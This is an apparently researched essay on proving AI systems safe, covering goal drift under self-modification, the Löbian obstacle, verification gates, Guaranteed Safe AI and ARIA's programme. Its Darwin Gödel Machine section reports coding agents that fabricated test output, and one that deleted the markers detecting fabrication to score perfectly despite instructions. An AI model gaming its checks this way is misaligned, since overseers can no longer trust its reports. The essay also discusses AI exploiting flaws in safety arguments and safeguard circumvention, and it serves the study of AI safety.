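Proof is attractive because every modification shares the same doubt, which is whether the axioms are true. The correlation objection therefore leaves Yudkowsky's reasoning intact but weakens the case for proof in particular, because any method of self-modification would do if people had good grounds to think that its modifications shared all their doubtful points.

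If each change after a corruption had a one-in-ten chance of undoing it, the AI would have corrupted goals only about one hundred-thousandth of the time in the long run. That repair rate is realistic for bugs that make an AI slower or less accurate, since the AI has good reason to fix them. Corrupted goals are harder to repair. Someone who has taken Yudkowsky's pill, for example, enjoys murder and no longer wants the antidote. An AI that demands proof that each change preserves its standard would protect a corrupted standard as carefully as the original.

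Michael Wilson, who directed research at Bitphase AI, wrote on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence that any significant uncertainty that compounds with each self-modification would quickly make a theory of friendliness useless for an AI that was rapidly improving itself. He thought the AI might fix flaws in the theory, but it would need an accurate description of what the theory was supposed to achieve. He was open to a hybrid in which designers prove some constraints and then calculate, perhaps with experimental evidence, that the AI will probably stay friendly within them, but he preferred a full proof if anyone could produce one.

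People can also do the repairing, as long as they notice the corruption and the AI can't stop them.

**Falling risk.** The AI may get better at checking its changes. Let the risk at change k be

pₖ = 10⁻³ / 2^k,

so that it starts at one in 2,000 and halves every time. The sum of all these risks, over infinitely many changes, is 10⁻³ × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 10⁻³. The chance that at least one of several events happens can't be greater than the sum of their chances, so the goals survive for ever with a probability of at least 99.9%. In general, goals have some chance of lasting for ever exactly when the risks add up to a finite total (and no single change is certain to corrupt them).

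An infinite total isn't necessarily alarming, though. If the risk at change k is 10⁻³/k, the total grows without limit, but so slowly that a million changes carry a risk of 1.4%. Nobody needs a guarantee over infinitely many changes. An AI that builds ten successors, with a 0.1% risk each time, has a total risk of about 1%. That might be far too high for a superintelligence, but it has little to do with accumulation.

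Knowing that the risk is falling is harder. In the halving example, the risk drops below one in a billion by the twentieth change, and supporting that figure with tests would take more than three billion passes. A developer who can't run that many tests would need some other reason to believe the figure, such as a proof or a very good theory of how the AI checks its work.

### Systems that change by training

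Yudkowsky's argument suits an AI that edits its own source code, but trained networks don't change this way. Retraining one shifts a huge number of weights slightly, and nobody can identify the weights that contain the goal and prove that they still serve the same function. Researchers have proved some properties of trained networks, but they haven't proved that a large language model keeps its goals through retraining.

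It isn't clear how to count an AI's changes to itself. A commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* said that any agent that takes in information is implicitly modifying itself all the time, which would make the number of changes enormous for almost any AI. Another replied that a calculator's memory changes while its rules stay fixed, and that only a change to the rules should count. By that definition, a language model with fixed weights makes no changes to itself, although the notes it keeps may greatly alter what it does.

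A third commenter doubted that the paper's model had anything to do with the AI people would eventually build. The commenter pointed out that the Chinese economy also improves itself, as does a chess program that adjusts how it evaluates positions based on which evaluations win games. The commenter thought there might be ten billion models about as plausible, so working on any one was unlikely to help. Yudkowsky answered that he would be interested in a paper about an economy that builds another economy and provably keeps the same basic prices. He said the purpose of a formal model was to get started, so that people could say exactly what it failed to do.

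The commenter has so far been right about what people would build. The research was still worth doing, for the reason Yudkowsky gave in his reply. Its main result was a precise difficulty that nobody would have found by discussing self-improvement in general terms.

### The Löbian obstacle

The difficulty concerns an agent that takes an action only if it has proved that the action is safe. Its proofs are in a formal system L, which is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. The agent considers building a successor that thinks faster but follows the same rule and also uses L.

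1. The agent can prove that its successor will take an action only after finding a proof in L that the action is safe.
2. It can't foresee which actions those will be. If it could work them all out in advance, it wouldn't need a faster successor.
3. It therefore needs a general principle: whenever L proves that an action is safe, the action really is safe.
4. This principle amounts to saying that L is sound, at least about safety. L cannot prove it, so the agent cannot approve the successor.

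Step 4 depends on two theorems. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that L can prove "if L proves S, then S is true" only for statements S that L already proves.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's. Suppose that L proves "if L proves S, then S is true". If we add "S is false" to L as an axiom, the enlarged system can prove that L does not prove S. L fails to prove S exactly when adding "S is false" causes no contradiction, so the enlarged system can prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. Adding "S is false" to L therefore causes a contradiction, which means that L proves S.

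The designers also cannot solve the problem by adding L's soundness to L as another axiom. That would produce a new system, and the agent would need to trust its proofs too. If they wrote an axiom stating that everything the new system proves is true, even what it proves using that axiom, then by Löb's theorem the system would prove every statement, including "0 = 1" and "this action is safe" for any action.

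The result is awkward because nothing is wrong with the successor. Mathematicians reasoning outside the system would agree that L is sound and that the successor is as safe as its parent, but the agent can't reach that conclusion by the only kind of reasoning it accepts.

### Partial solutions and what came later

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker proof system than its parent's. A stronger system can prove a weaker one sound, so the parent can approve the successor. But some strength is lost with every generation, so if the first agent has enough for a thousand generations, the thousandth can't approve a successor. This may be acceptable for an AI that needs only a few successors, but it isn't the stable repeating pattern that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted.

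Another solution in their paper, called parametric polymorphism, lets every generation keep the same system. The system has an extra symbol, κ, for a whole number that the axioms don't specify. An agent must prove that its action is safe for the next κ steps. Under a restricted axiom of trust, if the system proves a statement about κ, and κ is greater than zero, the statement is true of κ − 1.

The successor acts only when it has proved κ steps of safety, so its parent may conclude that the successor's actions are safe for κ − 1 steps. Building the successor takes one more step, which makes up the κ safe steps the parent had to prove. Since κ could be any whole number, people outside the system can conclude that the pattern stays safe indefinitely. Löb's theorem does not block the argument, because a proof of safety for κ steps lets the system conclude only that κ − 1 steps are safe.

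This works for agents that use strict logic in a known environment. The paper extends its methods to partly unknown deterministic environments, but only crudely to probabilities. In the post, Yudkowsky explains why probabilities are harder to handle. Logic is monotonic, meaning that a valid proof stays valid whatever else the agent learns. One part of an AI can therefore suggest changes by any method, and another part can safely accept those that come with a proof. But a true argument that a change is probably safe may leave out a fact that would make the change look dangerous, so the part that checks the argument must also take into account how the other part selected it.

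The post also describes an unsolved problem for agents with limited computing power. Such an agent can't find the best possible successor, but accepting any successor that is good enough is too weak a criterion.

Later researchers made progress on the logic. *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz, 2013) replaces "true" and "false" with probabilities and proves that a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities and be right to within any margin, however small. The proof shows that such an assignment exists but gives no way to compute it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that a computer could in principle run. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them and, over time, learns to defer to its own later, better-informed estimates.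 The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and it doesn't specify which successors an agent should approve.

Too much self-trust is also a danger, which Yudkowsky described in 2013 as the procrastination paradox. An agent has to press a button eventually, but it doesn't matter when. It builds a successor that acts only if it can prove that someone will press the button. The agent trusts the successor's proofs, concludes that the button will be pressed, and doesn't press it. The successor reasons the same way about its own successor, and nobody ever presses the button.

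### Self-improvement by proof and by benchmark

In his 2006 draft, Yudkowsky mentioned a related idea, the Gödel machine of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003). It is a design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own code, the available information about its surroundings, and the quantity it should maximise. While one part of the program works on its ordinary task, another searches for proofs. If the search finds a proof that switching to a new program now would yield a higher expected total of that quantity than continuing to search, the machine switches.

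The design combines a preservation theorem with a promise of improvement, because the machine judges every rewrite by its current goal. But the machine will reject good changes if it can't prove their benefit. It also runs into the Löbian obstacle when the value of a rewrite depends on trusting proofs that the new version will find. Yudkowsky considered Schmidhuber's criterion for switching underspecified.

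Zhang, Hu and colleagues gave up the proof requirement in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) because it is impossible in practice to prove most changes beneficial. They started with a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to work on software. The agent edits its own code, and the researchers test the new version on programming tasks. Versions that still work go into an archive, from which the system picks the parents of later versions. It is more likely to pick versions that perform better, but it can also pick weaker ones, since a change that looks useless at first may lead to a good one.

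After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent had given itself better tools for editing files and a way to compare several attempted solutions. It changed only the program around its language model, a trained network that stayed the same.

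The researchers also reported that some agents invented the output of tests they had never run, then took it as evidence that their code worked. When the researchers scored agents on avoiding this, one got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect invented output, despite instructions not to.

That is close to what Yudkowsky warned about in 2013, because the agent changed the code that determined how its goal was measured and scored higher on the benchmark for doing so. But the researchers found the fault by reading the record of changes, and the archive still contained earlier versions without it, so one bad change did not corrupt everything that came after. The accumulation argument depends on there being a single line of descent and nobody outside to repair it, whereas this system had several lines and people who could repair them.

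AI companies also use tests to choose their next models. Nobody has proved that good behaviour carries over from one large language model to the next, so companies rely on tests and human review for that assurance. They still produce only a few generations a year, but the accumulation argument will matter more if AI models take over both building and checking their successors.

### Gates that learn and gates that verify

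Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, gives a mathematical argument for preferring verification. A gate is a program that accepts or rejects each change an AI proposes to make to itself. Scrivens requires that a gate's chances of accepting an unsafe change add up to a finite total, as in the halving example. The gate must also keep accepting safe changes without limit, since a gate that rejects everything is safe but useless.

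Let δₖ be the chance that the gate accepts change k if it is unsafe, and TPRₖ the chance that it accepts the change if it is safe. If safe and unsafe changes look sufficiently alike to the gate, then

TPRₖ ≤ C × δₖ^β,

where C is a constant and β is between 0 and 1. Making the gate stricter about unsafe changes therefore makes it reject safe ones too. In the halving example, with C = 2 and β = 1/2, the expected number of safe changes accepted is below 0.16, even if the AI proposes safe changes for ever. Keeping the total risk finite can thus bring improvement to a stop, a cost that the calculation with pₖ alone conceals.

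In the experiments, a small network with 240 parameters steered a simulated robot around obstacles while random changes altered the network's parameters. All eighteen learned gates failed. One accepted 37% of unsafe changes and 42% of safe ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Another rejected every change after the 42nd step.

Scrivens's alternative starts from a controller known to keep the robot some distance from every obstacle. It then calculates how far the robot's path can shift for a given change in the parameters. Any change too small to use up the spare distance must be safe, so the gate only has to measure the size of the change. The gate accepted all 500 changes, with no errors.

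The comparison is less fair than it looks, because the changes that this gate accepted were about thirty times smaller than those given to the learned gates. It would have accepted fewer than one in a million changes of the size the learned gates were given. The AI can go further by moving to the edge of the safe region and starting a new region there, but it must first check itself again by running the simulation. In one set of experiments with a robot arm and obstacles, the gate let through unsafe changes in one run in five, six of them in 400 checks. It had relied on an estimate of how sensitive the robot was to changes. For small networks, Scrivens also provides proved sensitivity bounds, but these make the safe regions much smaller.

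The theorem also doesn't quite establish a division between classification and verification, because the verifying gate accepts or rejects changes just as a classifier does. If safe and unsafe changes overlapped for this gate as the theorem assumes, it too could keep its error rate at zero only by rejecting every safe change. It avoids this by using information that completely separates some safe changes from unsafe ones. A learned gate with such information would avoid it too, and Scrivens lists perfectly separable changes among the cases to which the results don't apply.

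For a language model, the main difficulty is defining "safe". Scrivens fine-tuned a model with 7.6 billion parameters for 200 steps, and counted it as safe if it passed a check on ten hostile prompts. The gate accepted 79% of the steps without a new check, and the checks on the rest found no violations. With fifty prompts, 20 of the 49 checks failed, and the model no longer counted as safe at the end. Scrivens acknowledges that the experiment tests the mechanism, not the adequacy of the safety check, and that the sensitivity figures at this scale are estimates. The guarantee also covers only a fixed set of conditions, in this case the prompts on the list.

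## What a proof about an AI depends on

The mathematics of Scrivens's gate was no help in deciding how many hostile prompts a language model must pass before it counts as safe. Anyone who proves something about an AI similarly still has to find out whether they proved the right thing and whether the real system matches their description of it. A proof therefore moves the empirical question from the AI's behaviour to the premises of the proof. This helps a lot if the premises are easier to check than the behaviour, but not much otherwise.

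### Adding up the doubts

Suppose the designers of an AI have a proof that it meets its specification. People may still come to harm because the specification misses something, because the world model is wrong, or because the proof or its checker contains a mistake. The theorem may also allow some risk openly, for example by stating only that the chance of harm is below one in a thousand. If none of the three faults is present, the theorem is true of the real system, and the chance of harm is at most what the theorem allows. So

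P(harm) ≤ P(specification misses something) + P(world model is wrong) + P(proof or checker is faulty) + risk the theorem allows.

With numbers invented for illustration, this might be

2% + 3% + 0.1% + 0 = 5.1%.

The zero means the theorem rules out harm completely, but someone who accepts the other numbers should still allow for a risk of up to 5.1%.

The sum is an upper limit even if the faults tend to occur together. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.999, or 5.04%. The actual risk of harm may be much lower, because many faults hurt nobody. If only one fault in ten led to harm, the risk would be about 0.5%. The sum also shows where more work would help. A perfect proof would lower the limit only from 5.1% to 5%, while halving the doubt about the world model would lower it to 3.6%.

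Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made the general point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They were writing about reports that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, was extremely unlikely to destroy the Earth. If X is the disaster and A means that the safety argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A report that puts the risk at one in a billion gives only P(X | A). Suppose (again with invented numbers) that one such argument in a thousand has a serious flaw, and that the chance of disaster in those cases is one in 10,000. The second term is then one in ten million, a hundred times the figure in the report. Ord and his co-authors divide the ways an argument can fail into a wrong theory, a wrong model and a wrong calculation. They don't list a wrong specification separately, presumably because everyone agrees on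 what counts as destroying the Earth.

An AI that searches for the best plan it can get approved may find a flaw in the safety report and exploit it, whereas a flaw in the collider's report leaves the risk about where it was. Suppose errors in the world model cause one plan in 10,000 to be wrongly approved. If the AI submitted plans at random, it would rarely submit one of these. But a search through a million plans will include about a hundred of them, and the AI will submit one if it scores highest, even without any ill will. The share of faults that lead to harm can therefore rise from one in ten towards ten in ten as the AI gets better at searching.

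### From secret messages to harmless advice

Rabin's encryption system, which is as hard to break as a large number is to factor, shows how a specification can miss something. The owner chooses two large primes and publishes their product, n. Anyone can send the owner a number by squaring it, dividing the square by n and transmitting the remainder. The owner, who knows the primes, can easily find the square roots of the remainder modulo n. There are usually four, and any two that are not each other's negatives reveal the primes. Rabin's proof uses this fact to show that a general method for reading the messages could also be used to factor n.

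Soon afterwards, as MIRI recounts, the cryptographer Ron Rivest pointed out that an attacker can find the primes by tricking the owner into decrypting messages of the attacker's choice. Take n = 77, which is far too small for real use. The attacker picks 10, squares it to get 100, and sends the remainder, 23. The square roots of 23 here are 10, 32, 45 and 67, and the owner can't tell which one the attacker started from. If the owner answers 32, the attacker subtracts 10 to get 22, and the largest common factor of 22 and 77 is 11. The answer 45 leads to 7 in the same way. With either prime, the attacker can find the other and read every message. The other two answers reveal nothing, but the attacker can try again with a new number.

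Rabin's theorem was still true, and the attack relies on the same fact about square roots as his proof. Rabin had assumed an attacker who only sees encrypted messages, but Rivest described one who can also get messages decrypted. Cryptographers later wrote definitions of security that give attackers this power. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an early version of another system, RSA, using only the error messages it returned after failed attempts. Other attackers have recovered secrets by measuring a computer's electricity use or the radiation it gives off, which security proofs usually leave out.

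Cryptographers have been able to improve their definitions because a break is easy to recognise and they can replace a broken system. Secrecy is also a fairly simple goal. MIRI thinks friendliness is much harder to specify, because doing so takes a good deal of philosophy, which humans are notoriously bad at.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. A robust specification of harm would need a very detailed world model. The designers could instead forbid the chatbot from giving advice it believes is harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

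A measurable stand-in for harm is easier to specify than harm itself, but it may stop tracking harm once a system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If the medicine AI had to keep hospital admissions low, it could send sick people home. A specification that works well enough for a weak system may therefore fail for one that is better at planning.

### What memory chips do when nobody writes to them

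Proofs about software usually assume that a memory cell keeps its value until a program writes to it. Operating systems rely on this to keep one program from altering another's data. The assumption is false for many chips because of the rowhammer effect, in which rapid access to neighbouring cells can change the value of the cell between them.

Yoongu Kim and colleagues reported in 2014 that they could cause such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, in some cases with as few as 139,000 accesses. The next year, researchers at Google used the effect to take full control of a computer from an ordinary program. Kim's team found the errors by testing chips, and checking every line of a proof about ideal memory would not have revealed them. The website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies quotes Einstein's remark on the general difficulty, that the laws of mathematics are not certain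 as far as they refer to reality.

The designers can repair the model, for example by assuming only that a cell keeps its value if the cells around it receive fewer than N accesses before the next memory refresh, and then proving that the machine never reaches N. But someone has to measure N, and it can be lower in newer chips. By 2020 researchers had found newer chips that failed after fewer than 5,000 accesses, because manufacturers had packed the cells more closely. A proof that used the figure from 2014 would not hold for those chips.

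### Mistakes in the proof itself

In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues presented a new kind of digital signature, which they claimed was more efficient and more secure than its rivals. Two years later, Hwang and colleagues showed that it was easy to break. MIRI reports that the cause was an unnoticed error in a four-page proof.

A proof checker would have rejected the bad step. Checkers can be very small. Tegmark and Omohundro mention one with 300 lines of Python that can check proofs from the standard axioms of mathematics. As in chip design, only the checker has to be trustworthy, which is why the 0.1% in the example is much smaller than the other figures. That figure might be too low if a powerful AI writes the proofs, since an AI that searches hard for something the checker will accept could also find a bug in the checker. Running several checkers written by different people would help.

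### An old dispute about proving programs correct

Computer scientists argued about the value of such proofs long before anyone wanted them for AI. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, explained it to one another, simplified it and used the result elsewhere, which tends to expose mistakes. De Millo and his co-authors concluded that proofs about programs would never go through the process that makes mathematics reliable, because they are long and tedious and hardly anyone wants to read them.

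The reaction to the article was hostile. Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of program proofs, called an early version "a political pamphlet from the middle ages", and Omohundro has blamed the article for setting computer science back by decades. The best reply to the article is that a machine can check the proofs. Nobody published the flaw in the signature scheme for two years, but a proof checker could have found the bad step immediately.

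That reply doesn't address the article's further point that a program is formal but people's reasons for wanting it are not. The step from one to the other must therefore be informal, and no checker can confirm it. People have to read the specification, argue about it and try it on examples, which is much like the social process that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described.

The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). We can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but Fetzer argued that we can know only by experience what effects a program has when it runs on a physical machine. On this view, the phrase "program verification" is misleading because it confuses the two.

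Ten researchers in the field wrote to the journal to denounce the article as ill-informed, irresponsible and dangerous. They felt he had misrepresented what they claimed. Yet some people working on verification said much the same as Fetzer. Avra Cohn had worked on proofs about Viper, a British microprocessor for safety-critical uses. She wrote in 1989 that logical reasoning applies neither to a physical device nor to an intention. (A company that had licensed Viper later sued Britain's Ministry of Defence for exaggerating what had been proved, but went out of business before the case came to court.)

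Fetzer was right that no proof can establish how a physical machine will behave without an empirical premise. But the logician Jon Barwise pointed out that this is true whenever mathematics is applied to the world, including when an engineer calculates the load on a bridge. Some doubt about the model always remains, but Fetzer's argument doesn't show that the doubt is large. A proof that assumes only that a processor adds correctly leaves much less room for doubt than one that relies on an assumption about how governments would respond to a superintelligence.

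### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 co-authors, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, have made the fullest attempt so far to state all these premises openly. They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee based on a specification, a world model and a verifier. The specification defines which effects are acceptable, ideally after public deliberation about how much risk to take. The world model predicts what would happen if the AI produced a given output, and must cover every future effect relevant to the specification. The verifier establishes that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model.

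The AI's output takes effect only if the verifier approves it. The guarantee doesn't depend on how developers trained the AI or whether they understand it. It can be a proof that harm never happens within the model, or a proved upper bound on the probability of harm, which is the last term in the sum of doubts.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The levels in different columns aren't equivalent.

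| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges decide | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI | Standardised tests |
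| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logic, with some concepts learned by neural networks | Automated search for inputs that cause failure |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI, all audited by humans | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
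| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | A method that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in every context | The same, starting where failures are likeliest |
| 8 | | | Coverage with a known bound after a finite time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the chance of failure, or a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for humans to check |

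The verifier column puts testing and proof on a single scale. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need level 8 or higher, so they consider ordinary testing too weak. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Level 10 adds little to a formal proof, since people can trust a simple checker without reading the proof.

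A high level in one column can't make up for a low level in another. For example, a level 9 verifier with a level 1 world model would give a rigorous bound, but only on what happens in a simulator that nobody understands.

The worked examples differ greatly in difficulty. For an AI that translates programs from one language to another, the specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to lack certain classes of security fault. The world model consists of the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Both are feasible with present methods, at least for small programs. For an AI that diagnoses patients, the specification requires precise diagnosis and effective treatment, and the world model is a model of the human body and its surroundings, which describes the problem more than it explains how to solve it.

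Dalrymple and colleagues have some ways to work with a poor world model. One is to prove safety for a whole range of human behaviour, instead of predicting exactly what people will do. For example, the medicine AI might have to show that a prescription is safe whether the patient takes none of the pills, some of them or the whole packet at once. But if the range is wide enough, there may be no useful prescription that passes.

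They also include uncertainty about the model. If the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a specification proved for n steps will hold in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. Suppose ε is one in a million and each step lasts a minute. The guaranteed probability is then 99.9% for a day but only 59% for a year. The designers could approve the system for one day at a time and shut it down, or hand over to a simpler backup, if observations no longer fit the model. This helps only if they would notice a misfit before it did harm. Otherwise, the guaranteed probability over a year of daily approvals is still 59%.

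One objection is that the world is too complicated for any such model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and theirs makes them explicit. This is true, but the approaches don't all rely on the same beliefs. A drug trial uses real patients, so researchers can find out that a drug damages the liver without knowing how the liver works.

Proponents of formal proof also argue that an AI could carry out a complicated plan to take over only if it could predict the world well, which would mean that a good enough world model is possible. But that model might exist only inside the AI, in a form nobody can audit, and an AI can also do great harm without predicting that harm. The argument gives some reason to expect progress in modelling, but much less reason to expect it in time.

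### The claim that proof is the only path

The year before, Tegmark and Omohundro, who also helped write the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, had made the stronger claim that only proof can guarantee safe and controlled AGI. In their plan, AI systems may discover algorithms and write programs, but powerful hardware runs a program only if it carries a proof that it obeys the rules. They expect that these programs generally won't be neural networks, which look too messy to verify. Researchers or other AIs would instead extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code.

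Tegmark and Omohundro base part of their argument on Gödel's completeness theorem, which is different from his incompleteness theorems. The completeness theorem is that any statement that is true in every structure that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since computers have finitely many states, Tegmark and Omohundro infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AGI may find.

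If no proof exists that a completely described computer is safe, then it is unsafe, since one could in principle prove a safe computer safe by checking all its states. But a computer with one gigabyte of memory has about 2^8,600,000,000 states, and a proof that it is safe may be much too long for anyone to find. The lack of a known proof therefore doesn't show that a system is unsafe. When the axioms describe only part of the world, a safe system may have no proof at all. If they leave out the locks on a hospital's doors, nobody can prove from them that intruders stay out, even if the locks are excellent.

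Their better, more practical argument is that a test record is weak protection against an adversary who looks for cases the testers missed, while a proof covers every case in its model. They add that even a superintelligence can't do what is provably impossible. But it can do things that are impossible only in the model. Their paper describes an attack on a chip in which a hidden capacitor gains charge whenever a rare instruction runs and eventually lets the attacker in. A proof about the intended circuit would not cover this attack. They propose to protect manufacturing so that nobody can add such a part. Their list of open problems includes how to bound the errors that come from treating a physical device as a computation.

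The Guaranteed Safe AI paper is more cautious. Dalrymple and colleagues accept probabilistic guarantees and say there may be other ways to get them, such as extracting an understandable policy from a network and proving properties of that policy directly. They want to develop proofs alongside evaluations and other methods, and use several layers of protection.

### Dickson and Omohundro on modelling the physical world

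Andrew Dickson has criticised both papers in detail. He doubts that anyone will soon prove that an AI is safe in the physical world, and points out that engineers have no such proofs for existing machines.

One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to check the onboard software for internal bugs, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a short circuit wouldn't disable the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

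Biology is much harder. Dickson argues that to predict precisely whether an unfamiliar virus will harm people, researchers would have to simulate its effects on a human body over years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need initial data. Scientists at Google have mapped about a millionth of a human brain in 1.4 petabytes of data, so mapping a whole brain at that level of detail would require about a million times as much.

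Omohundro answers that engineers get dependable results without simulating everything. The world has about five million bridges, and collapses are rare enough to make the news. Engineers have rules for designing bridges and know where the rules apply. Someone could write these rules in a formal language, and a checker could confirm that an AI's design obeys them. The history of bridges partly supports him. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with less than 0.4% per decade once engineers had better theory.

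Another participant objected that the rules work because the people using them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to fall could obey every rule and look for a weakness that the rules don't cover. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would not withstand such an adversary. He proposes proving that a design resists every attack available to a specified class of adversaries. That would be an improvement, but someone still has to specify the class, and Rabin's system failed because its class was too small.

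On DNA, Omohundro says that he and Tegmark never meant to predict which sequences are harmful. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the synthesis machine would provably refuse all others. This proposal is sensible and much easier to carry out, but it is narrower than what the papers propose. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI systems for biochemical design would make only things that were "provably safe for humans", and one example in the Guaranteed Safe AI paper has a world model of how molecular structures relate to disease. Dickson was therefore criticising something the papers do propose, though they also propose the narrower kind of guarantee. With a list, the board has to use experiments and experience to decide which sequences are harmful.

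Omohundro also cited the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed in 2024 after a container ship lost power and hit it. He thought better guarantees for ships and bridges could prevent such disasters. A critic replied that power supplies never fail on a circuit diagram, and that nobody can model one down to its basic physics. At most, engineers could prove that a modelled power supply withstands a list of threats. Omohundro conceded that nobody can prevent all physical failures. He wants to bound their probability accurately and limit the damage. Those bounds would have to come partly from records of how real equipment fails.

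Dickson is right that no one is close to proving that an AI will not harm people. Omohundro is right that much smaller guarantees would be worth having, and Dickson agrees that verifying code is useful. They seem to disagree mostly about how far such guarantees can extend before AI becomes dangerous.

Dickson argues that even if the model were perfect, the buyer of a machine that comes with a proof would still need a way to know that the proof is about this machine, without hidden changes or manufacturing defects. A person using a chatbot over the internet is worse off because they can't inspect the machine at all. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a research programme's plan from May 2026, treats this as an open problem. Existing work on cryptography and secure supply chains may help, but nobody has yet adapted it for this purpose.

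### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public attempt to put these ideas into practice is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund risky research. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Its first director was Dalrymple, whose *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023) had suggested combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs. Nora Ammann now directs it.

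ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials while a "gatekeeper" checked its outputs against a world model and a specification. It hoped this would persuade others to release powerful AI only through gatekeepers. One group of researchers would build the languages and tools, a non-profit would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning, and others would apply the results.

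ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities the money was meant to develop, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant. The £18 million went to the tools instead.

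ARIA later dropped the second round of physical applications as well and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser and Ammann took over. ARIA had hoped the programme would offer a safer way to release powerful AI than the general-purpose chatbot, hypothesising that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, it changed course because it now considers that hypothesis false. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme aims to make society more resilient with verified software and hardware.

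ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to difficulty modelling the physical world, but the changes do make the modelling easier. Dalrymple's favourite demonstration in November 2025 was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. A firewall controls which data may pass, so its designers can state the requirement without modelling the power grid or the people who depend on it.

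The programme has so far produced more groundwork than guarantees. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 funded projects for theory alone, which together are meant to produce one dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs. These languages should be able to describe systems that combine software, physical processes, chance and neural networks, which existing languages mostly handle separately.

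ARIA highlights an applied project on medicine supply chains. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models, and identified the most promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test AI systems. This work is useful preparation, but it has not yet produced a proof about an AI that manages real medicines.

Ammann expects AI to make proofs far easier to produce, and says that people will then be relying mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. In the invented example, easier proofs could remove the 0.1% but leave the other 5%. Part of the programme therefore develops ways for people to examine specifications, for instance by having AI systems find edge cases and hidden assumptions. Another part studies how the people affected by a system could help decide which risks are acceptable.

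In August 2026 ARIA moved the programme into a broader research area called Trust Everything, Everywhere, keeping Dalrymple's original remit and without affecting active funding. In its *Safeguarded AI* call for cybersecurity projects, ARIA asks teams to build important software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, and to state what they assume about attackers. A separate team will then try to break each verified system. This is needed because a proof can't show that the first team considered every kind of attacker. Someone has to look for the kinds that the team missed, as Rivest did with Rabin's system.

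## What has been proved so far about software and trained networks

Researchers have already done what ARIA is asking for, with one team verifying a real program and another trying to break it. The verified parts have held up well, and most of the bugs have been found at the boundaries of those parts. Theorems about trained networks are much weaker. They mostly show that small changes to one particular input do not change the answer.

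### The seL4 kernel

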